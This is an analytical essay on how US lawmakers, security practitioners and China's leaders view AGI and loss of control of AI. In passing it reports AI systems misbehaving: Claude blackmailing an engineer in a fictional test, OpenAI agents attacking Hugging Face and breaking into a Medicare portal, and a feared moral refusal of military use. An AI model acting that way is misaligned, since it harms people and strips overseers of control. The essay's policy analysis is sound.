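At the Senate hearing in September 2024, Richard Blumenthal said that AI as smart as people (AGI) could deceive them, conceal facts from them and have "a mind of its own" in warfare. His words appear in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of politicians' statements on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone.

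By June 2025 some members of Congress were asking about specific experiments and mechanisms. That month the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead, with witnesses including Mark Beall and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, placed in a fictional company, tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark answered that safety testing might reduce such behaviour. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer," Dunn replied.

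Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, explained that modern AI systems, rather than programmers, in effect write the rules they follow. He then asked about the risks once AI systems do their own research and development. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised outside checks on safety standards, and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme military uses. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said this level of awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

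Most of the session was still about beating China. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to contain. She had spent most of her time on two other subjects, which left the witnesses no time to answer.

In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable. Members discussed a much wider range of subjects, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use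 lethal force. Burlison praised a company's automated factories as "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen" and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Several members were also uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers because it was good at hacking. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to spend heavily on safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

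The questions in 2025 were more technical than those in 2026, which came from members not particularly known for an interest in AI. This could mean concern has spread through Congress faster than knowledge. But the committees had different jobs and witnesses, and a committee on China attracts members who already think about strategic technology.

At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate. In late November she shared Alexandr Wang's essay on superintelligence and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to restrain the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", as VOA reported. She may already have held this view in April without mentioning it. If she did not, the incidents and warnings in between are an obvious explanation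 for the change.

### China, jobs and loss of control

Members who agree that AI is enormously important often worry about different dangers. Of the 21 people on the analyst's list, seven, including six Republicans, were concerned only or mainly with losing to China. Thirteen had expressed at least some concern about safety, though for Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, the concern was that criminals might use AI to create a pandemic. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was more concerned that the economic and spiritual effects of advanced AI could make democracies collapse.

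People who fear losing the AI race usually assume that whoever builds the most capable AI will be able to direct it. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Torres expected the country that wins to set the rules for everyone else. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has said that the race to be first in AI may turn out to be "the race to be the first to lose control". Torres and Beyer both take superintelligence seriously, but in these remarks only Beyer addresses whether anyone could control it.

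AI could put millions of people out of work without being superintelligent or disobeying its owners. An obedient AI might do so faster, because companies would trust it more. Dave Min, a California Democrat, told the April roundtable that people would soon feel the effects of AI, and that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare. Whether he is right depends on how fast companies adopt AI and how easily people find other work.

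Concern about losing control of AI depends on a more technical claim, that developers cannot reliably make very capable systems do what people intend. A member of Congress can thoroughly understand the race with China or the threat to employment without having considered this claim. The number of people who call AI the most important technology of the century is therefore a poor measure of understanding.

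The claim about control ought to matter to members who care mainly about China, because a lead in AI is much less useful if nobody can control the AI. Beall made roughly this argument in June 2025. He wanted America to keep up its ordinary competition with China for wealth and military strength, but to explore narrow talks with it about the race to superintelligence, which he said could leave every country worse off. Moran seems to have accepted both parts. He still concentrates on China, but he has also called for investment in controlling AI and in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output.

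### What national security practitioners expect

The most detailed evidence about people who have worked inside government comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 practitioners and experts each answered more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council.

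| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 63% expected them by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will AI go from AGI to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most said less |
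| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which uses a much less demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four authors work, got a median of 2050 from its expert panel, using a more demanding definition of AGI. The practitioners expect AGI earlier than some forecasters do, but the definitions differ too much to say by how many years.

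The answers on control vary widely. "Operating outside human control" could describe an agent that escapes from a test for a weekend or a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence, and people who pictured different things would give different probabilities. Tkeshelashvili says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of 33 per cent doesn't support that, because it means at least half of the respondents thought it more likely than not that people would stay in control.

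Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and 61 per cent of them put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally considered acceptable. That is about 34 people, or three in ten of the whole sample. The 61 per cent includes 45 per cent who put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 per cent who put both in the same range. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

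The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. It campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, so it had an interest in the result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still published findings less useful to that campaign. A majority of respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent, and several dismissed the concept of AGI as unhelpful to policy.

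### Why the sample cannot represent the government

More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are well informed but a poor guide to what other officials believe. Suppose that one in twenty national security officials works on AI, and that three-quarters of those specialists expect AGI by 2035, compared with a quarter of their colleagues. Then about 28 per cent of all officials would expect it by 2035, but a survey in which 93 per cent of respondents were specialists would put the figure at about 72 per cent, even if everybody answered honestly.

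The institute's recruitment method probably increased the difference. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. An official who considers AGI a marketing term is less likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even for $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too many respondents who see AI as an important issue. The sample also includes former officials, who may speak more freely but no longer make decisions.

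The practitioners did not think their colleagues shared their views. In written comments, nearly all of them agreed that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. This complaint would be hard to explain if most officials expected AGI by 2032. It is some of the best evidence for the claim that much of the American government has not understood AI, because it comes from people who have worked there. But specialists in many fields think that others neglect their subject, and the practitioners did not all describe the same failure. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build it into military equipment. Another thought that leaders were so focused on risk that they were holding back innovation.

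Agreement among practitioners also doesn't guarantee that they are right. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 per cent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the survey's launch event that this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The difference may arise because practitioners know more than biologists about hostile states, or because they know less about how hard the laboratory work is.

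The survey closed shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it may understate how worried respondents are now. Within weeks, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee responded to the incident by asking OpenAI for a briefing.

### Agreement on testing, and little confidence in acting

About three-quarters of the practitioners rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure. In their comments, many said that the government lacks the staff and independent capacity to do it. One described an "expertise [and] capability dependence on industry voices", and others feared that companies could use this dependence to shape policy for profit. The recent troubles at CAISI, the government's main AI testing body, support these concerns.

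Respondents also doubted that anyone could act on a warning. Thirty-nine per cent were confident that reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, and 39 per cent were sceptical. They saw no framework or threshold for deciding how to act on such signs. Of the 42 who answered the section on cybersecurity, 28 per cent were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task, and nobody was highly confident. When asked about the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59 per cent of respondents named the speed of response and 48 per cent named laws and regulation.

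Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, argue in their foreword that practitioners have largely reached the right judgment but that this has not moved their institutions to act. They call this gap the finding that underlies all the others. A similar gap appeared in the American cities that ran successful trials and then failed to adopt the results. The survey cannot confirm that the institutions have failed to act, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked people what they thought and did not track what their agencies had done.

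The practitioners also agree less than the foreword implies. Between speed and safety, 38 per cent wanted an even balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed, so the two sides differed by three or four people. They were just as divided on how much risk is acceptable. Some of what looks like institutional paralysis could therefore be ordinary disagreement among experts. They were more united in opposing the kind of AI that the leading companies are trying to build. Only 10 per cent would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

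### What two administrations have said

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, gave the clearest account of that administration's beliefs in March 2025, a few weeks after it left office. He had approached the journalist Ezra Klein, who had also been hearing urgent warnings from people at AI laboratories. In their interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Buchanan said that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during President Trump's term. He said he had seen clear trends while working at the White House, where he had no product to sell.

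Buchanan gave a reason and a rough date, so he held a considered belief by the test used here. The interview's title overstates his evidence, because one adviser's account cannot prove what a president or a cabinet thought. The Biden administration's plans reflected his view unevenly. The administration restricted exports of advanced chips and set up an institute to test AI models, but Buchanan had much less to offer when Klein asked what the government should do about people who lose their jobs.

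Trump's first advisers on AI rejected Buchanan's forecast. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that believers in a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that several companies' models were performing at similar levels. This was informed disagreement, and Sacks based it on a claim that later evidence could contradict. One part of his argument is now weaker, because METR's assessment in November 2026 found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. But the leading companies have stayed fairly close together.

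It is harder to infer beliefs from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan compared the potential of AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once, and most of its policies aimed to help American companies build and sell AI faster. It also recommended research on interpretability and control, and government tests of the security risks of frontier models. Dean Ball, who has said that he was glad not to find China AGI-pilled, recalled in The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026) that he helped draft the plan. An official plan combines the views of many people, so someone who expects AGI can write parts of a document that contains no plans for it.

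The Pentagon was more explicit in its AI strategy of January 2026, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. The Pentagon knew of the concern about controlling AI but judged falling behind to be the greater danger.

### President Trump's statements

Before he returned to office, Trump had heard the idea that humans could lose control of AI. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said that some people say AI "takes over the human race", and that it was powerful and people had to be careful with it. He didn't say whether he believed it would take over.

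In September 2026, Trump responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace with three attacks in three days, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In the last, on 14 September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He blamed a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it.

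Vice President JD Vance made a more familiar argument the same day. According to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*, he said it felt strange that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a Trojan horse. Large companies do sometimes support rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. That is a reason to examine a proposal carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Vance's argument also doesn't apply to the more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who had asked for more regulation, many of whom could lose money if their employers slowed down.

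Trump sounded milder in an interview with Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes* on 6 November, three days after the midterm elections. According to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), he said he did not mind guardrails on AI safety, but added, "I don't want to put us in a deep second position". He thought China was only a year behind and had no guardrails. In fact, China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023. When Douthat asked whether he thought the risk was not real, Trump replied that it was "not nearly as real" as people say.

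Later that month, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA. "We have to watch it," he said, but he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it. As usual, he used the word to mean AI in general, not machines far more capable than people.

In these remarks, Trump may have softened his tone since September more than he changed his belief. He told Douthat that the risk "can be managed" by the Justice Department. As an example, he said that the department had told the leader of a big AI company, whom he would not name, to "get ready to go to jail", and that the person had then changed course. A president who controls AI by threatening executives is much the same guardrail that Trump recommended in September. Both times, he gave competition with China as his reason for limiting regulation.

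His example was a person reported for "doing something bad with AI". The threat of prison can deter executives from breaking the law and might make companies more careful with their systems. But it does not stop an AI system that is already acting outside its developer's control, and the developer may not know what the system is doing. OpenAI's staff took weeks to discover that an agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. Trump has said the risk is exaggerated, but in these statements he did not explain why the warnings about control are wrong.

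Trump also said little about the future of work. Douthat described Elon Musk's prediction of a "universal high income", in which nobody would need a job, and asked Trump, as a man who likes to work, whether that future appealed to him. Trump said no, then talked about data centres, which he said communities in places like West Virginia love, and about not losing "a cash cow" to other countries.

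## What China's leadership believes about AI

China's leaders settle most of their disagreements in private and then publish a common position. This gives outsiders fewer differing statements about AI to compare than they get from American politicians, who disagree in public. To learn what China's leaders believe, researchers have to study who briefs them, how they word their plans and speeches, how party newspapers explain the wording, and where the money goes.

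### How outsiders infer beliefs

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, occasionally holds a study session. An academic or government expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it, and Xi Jinping makes a speech. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains that the sessions inform senior leaders and let Xi show industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary of Xi's remarks, and outsiders learn who gave the lecture but seldom what was in it.

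The subjects of the Politburo's study sessions are some evidence of what China's leaders care about. AI is the only frontier technology that the Politburo has studied twice, in 2018 and 2025, according to udn's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, a Taiwanese news article. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. These figures measure attention, and leaders can pay close attention to AI without having considered AGI.

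Five-year plans matter more than speeches because lower officials have to carry them out. Party newspapers and journals often publish articles soon after a big announcement to explain what the leaders meant. Spending is harder to interpret in China than in the United States because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. If the government built no giant data centres, the reason could be that it doesn't believe in AGI or that it doesn't have the chips.

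### One term with two meanings

Translators usually render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) as "AGI". The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore refer to AGI, or merely to a system that can do many different jobs, such as ChatGPT.

Chinese officials and state bodies have often used 通用人工智能 in the weaker sense. A Politburo meeting called for its development in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, a *People's Daily* article a couple of months later referred to that meeting and explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. China Electronics News (2024), an industry newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". A report on the 通用人工智能 industry by the state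 research institute CCID (2025) opens with the size of the market for language models. If these writers had meant AGI in the English sense, they would have been saying that it already existed.

In one sentence of the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the planners encourage work on several kinds of AI and tell the country to "explore pathways" towards 通用人工智能. In the next, they promote general-purpose large models, using a different term, 通用大模型. Qian argues that because the plan treats the two as separate tracks, 通用人工智能 can no longer be safely read as general-purpose AI. 通用大模型 was also in regular official use by then. For example, a policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five "general purpose large models". The phrase "explore pathways" also supports Qian's reading, since planners would have no reason to explore pathways to something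 they thought they already had.

This is a good argument that the planners meant something beyond today's models, but it doesn't show how far beyond. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, cautions that the term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English. Beijing's city government used similar wording in 2023, when it wrote of "exploring new paths" towards 通用人工智能 through embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and through systems modelled on the brain. National planners may have borrowed a phrase that local officials had used for years. If so, its appearance in the plan is weak evidence that any national leaders changed their minds in 2026.

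### From the 2025 study session to the Five-Year Plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second session on AI. Helen Toner, now at CSET, noted that the published summary differed little from earlier party statements, although the technology had changed a great deal. The summary did not mention language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who works mainly on computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner took the choice of Zheng as another sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newer developments, though she added that Chinese regulators were clearly following them.

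Qian draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lecturer, seeing Zheng's invitation as the most direct example of scientists who believe in AGI gaining influence with China's top leaders. Zheng, an expert on computer vision, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. In July 2025 he described systems that would break a broad goal into tasks, carry them out and use the results to improve their own behaviour. Both readings depend on what Zheng told the Politburo, but neither Toner nor Qian knows what he said or whether he mentioned AGI.

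At the session, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and challenges. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, had not seen Chinese leaders use that word for AI risks before. The summary gives safety a whole paragraph, where a sentence or two would be normal. In it, Xi asks for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. He named no specific danger, so he could have meant anything from political content to loss of control over AI.

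Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), its guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The guidelines set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Local governments have copied these numbers into their own plans. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) repeats the 90 per cent target and adds a target for the city's core AI industries to reach a size of 250 billion yuan by 2030.

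These guidelines contain sweeping language about a revolutionary leap in productive forces. But their targets are for the number of people and organisations using AI, and a country could meet them with products not much better than those of 2025. The targets are therefore better evidence that Beijing expects AI to be used everywhere than that it expects AI to match human abilities.

The guidelines also show how fast new ideas can reach Chinese policy. The summary of the April session did not mention agents, but about four months later, in August 2025, the State Council set a national target for adopting them. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes the appearance of agents in the March 2026 plan as startlingly quick, because they had become popular only in the previous few months, but the State Council's target came about seven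 months before that plan.

According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, Xi told ministers in January 2026 that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, but he also warned provinces against reckless spending on it. On 30 January the Politburo studied "future industries", which also include nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave the lecture. In the summary translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asked for better foresight about frontier technologies and told officials at every level to learn more science. His only reference to danger in the summary is a call to guard against "related risks".

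The State Council held its own session on AI Plus twelve days later. The speaker was Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models. This weakens Toner's point about Zheng, because by early 2026 China's ministers were hearing from a scientist in the field she had found missing. Zhou has his own theory of AGI, in which AI learns from the physical world at the final stage. *李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用* (黃, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang, who chaired the session, still concentrated on large-scale commercial use.

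The Five-Year Plan followed in March. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* counts more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft. AGI gets half a sentence in about 140 pages. In a forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter took this as proof that the planners had no idea what AGI means, since it would be the most important invention in history. That could be the reason, though planners who thought AGI was possible but distant would also have mentioned it only briefly. Trivium suggests two other explanations: Beijing may doubt that scaling up current methods is the only route to AGI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

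### Pursuing AGI or putting AI to work

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published it in autumn 2025, before the Five-Year Plan. The paper argues that China's leaders treat frontier research and widespread use as two pillars of one policy. In its account, widespread use brings growth and keeps the party popular, while breakthroughs give China control of technology it would otherwise have to import. On this view, even a large number of documents about AI in factories would not be evidence against an interest in AGI.

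The foundation's best evidence is the institutions and programmes that Chinese authorities have backed. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. Officials who thought AGI was a fantasy would be unlikely to support such an institute. Anhui province offered subsidies that could reach millions of dollars for winning projects in a competition, and Shanghai began a programme in April 2025 that divides AGI into five fields.

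The argument about national policy is weaker because it relies on the ambiguity of the Chinese term. When the industry ministry told its staff in June 2025 to plan for "general large models" in manufacturing, the foundation concluded that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. But the Five-Year Plan distinguishes that term, 通用大模型, from AGI. If the 2026 plan refers to AGI because it separates the two terms, then earlier mentions of large models can't all be treated as mentions of AGI. The foundation also quotes the AI Plus guidelines at length, but none of those passages contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. And if Beijing's interest in deployment is compatible with pursuing AGI, it cannot also be evidence of that pursuit.

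The opposing view is that Beijing wants AI mainly for growth. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, drew a similar conclusion from Xi's emphasis on applications at the April 2025 session. She thinks Beijing believes it can win the competition with America by adopting AI widely. China Electronics News (2026) gives an economic reason for this strategy, arguing that the contest has moved from model performance to whole industries. It also acknowledges that China is still catching up in some technologies and is short of computing power.

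ChinaTalk staged this debate in early 2025 between an imaginary believer and sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. It defined "AGI-pilled" strictly, as the belief that AI able to surpass people in essentially all intellectual work is likely within years and justifies huge investment. The sceptic pointed out that after the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry listed 通用人工智能 for funding alongside the metaverse. The projects the ministry described would have data centres with 1,024 specialised chips, about one per cent the size of the largest American clusters. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years, or roughly $28 billion a year, but spread it across robots, new materials and much else.

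Some of that evidence is now out of date. The sceptic doubted that the state would pay for the ambitions of DeepSeek, whose founder has said its destination is AGI. By July 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek and investors expected the state to guarantee the company's future, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on that month's World AI Conference. A reply to the deployment view, also published in The Wire China in 2026, pointed to the strength of two new Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. These models show what the two companies can build, but they are only indirect evidence of what the Politburo expects.

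Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided that whatever people end up calling AGI is useful to the economy and has basic safeguards. She rejects the assumption that the party would never allow AGI because it fears anything it can't control. Her view fits the documents better than either of the stronger claims. No published text gives a date or a probability for AGI, so there is little sign that China's leaders are AGI-pilled in ChinaTalk's sense, though few American politicians would meet that definition either.

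### AGI with a body

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Her more original point is that many Chinese scientists and founders who do expect AGI have a different machine in mind. American laboratories mostly hope to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement in software. The Chinese version, as Zhang Peng of Z.ai describes it, is a loop that runs through the physical world:

1. A model learns to handle language and images and to make judgements about the physical world.
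2. It predicts what will happen if it acts.
3. It acts, through a robot or some other machine.
4. The result returns as a signal from which the model learns, and the loop begins again.

Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, argues for the third step on the grounds that existing data, however plentiful, contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from nothing else cannot go far beyond them. Some of the leaders' advisers have similar views. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), published in the same month that Yu briefed the Politburo, describes models that improve through contact with the real world and robots that could take intelligence out of the "world of bits".

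The loop would be much slower than the American one, because a robot takes time to pick up a box and a factory takes time to build the robot. It would also suit China, which has fewer advanced chips than the United States and far more factories. Qian thinks the leadership's conviction is real but probably developed alongside this convenience. Danish councillors were worse at reading a table when the answer was unwelcome, and a country short of chips has an obvious motive to believe that chips won't be decisive, just as American companies with plenty of chips have a motive to believe that they will be.

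A different view of AGI is not in itself a failure to understand. Someone who has followed the argument about data and concluded that AI needs a body could easily know the range of expert views and explain why informed people differ. The published texts fail only the last part of the test proposed earlier, because they don't specify what evidence would change the leaders' minds.

METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, with no robots involved, is evidence against the embodied picture because it suggests that the software loop can at least get started. Chinese organisations are working on this loop too. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, and the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement.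 If these claims are accurate, Chinese officials who associate AGI with robots might overlook rapid progress in their own country's software laboratories.

The embodied picture of AGI is even less useful for predicting when AI will become hard to control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies, and they could do damage whether or not they counted as AGI. A government could be wrong about AGI and still take loss of control seriously, so Xi's statements on control should be considered separately.

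### What Xi said about losing control

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But he also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", a question that did not arise with electricity. He said that AI must always remain under human control and called for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control".

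Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控, *shikong*) specific to AI. She adds that he had already warned of loss of control at the January session, but for future technologies in general. The published summary of that session does not include the phrase, so outsiders who rely on the summary cannot tell how strongly he worded the warning.

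Chinese terms for AI safety are ambiguous, as are those for AGI. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Chinese officials have often used it for public order. "Controllable" (可控) can mean that people can correct a system, that the party can censor it, or that China doesn't depend on foreigners to run it. Arcesati therefore doubts that Xi meant what Western researchers call alignment. She sees his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as one hint that he might have, since inherent risks could include flaws in how a model works. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal took a broader view of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power as AI spreads.

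People who attended the conference gave differing accounts of it. Triolo considered Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". He thinks China's AI safety specialists now deserve to be taken seriously. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same report, heard from people close to the regulators that safety in practice still means security and the control of information, above all keeping AI away from politically sensitive subjects. He found that Chinese laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were starting to pay it more attention. Both accounts could be accurate, since Xi may have adopted an idea that his bureaucracy hadn't yet begun to apply, or he may have meant by it roughly what the bureaucracy had always meant.

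### Safety as diplomacy

The day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang had proposed the body a year earlier, and it has its headquarters in Shanghai. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. He also criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint Beijing often makes about American restrictions.

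Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over who governs AI, and as a way to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. On a more generous reading, its plans for training and computing power closely match those for a fund that the UN wants to create. Graylin thinks Schaefer is right about China's intentions, but that the more generous reading is right about what WAICO will do.

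Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, points out that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she argues, Beijing has to address other countries' worries about safety if it wants to be a credible leader. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

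The speech alone can't show whether China's leadership fears losing control of AI, because a leader who only wanted foreign support would probably say much the same at a large international conference. It does show that people at the top of the Chinese state are aware of the idea.

Statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence of what the leadership believes, because they are less likely to be meant to impress foreigners. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks at a party study session in 2025. Lu notes that Xi also gave AI safety more substantial attention on 8 July 2026, when he addressed a national conference of scientists. In September China's cyberspace regulator, which has less reason than a president to please foreign visitors, updated its framework for AI safety. The framework now stresses the need to monitor for progress that exceeds people's expectations and their ability to keep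 control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. However, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised more traditional concerns, warning that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, as reported in Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. Parts of the Chinese government seem sincerely concerned about AI escaping control, but this concern seems newer and weaker than concern about AI producing politically unacceptable content.

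### Refusing to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later, on 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

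The objection had some basis in what Amodei wrote. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that he also wanted America to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. Even a Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI could have rejected a plan under which China would fall further behind, so the refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is.

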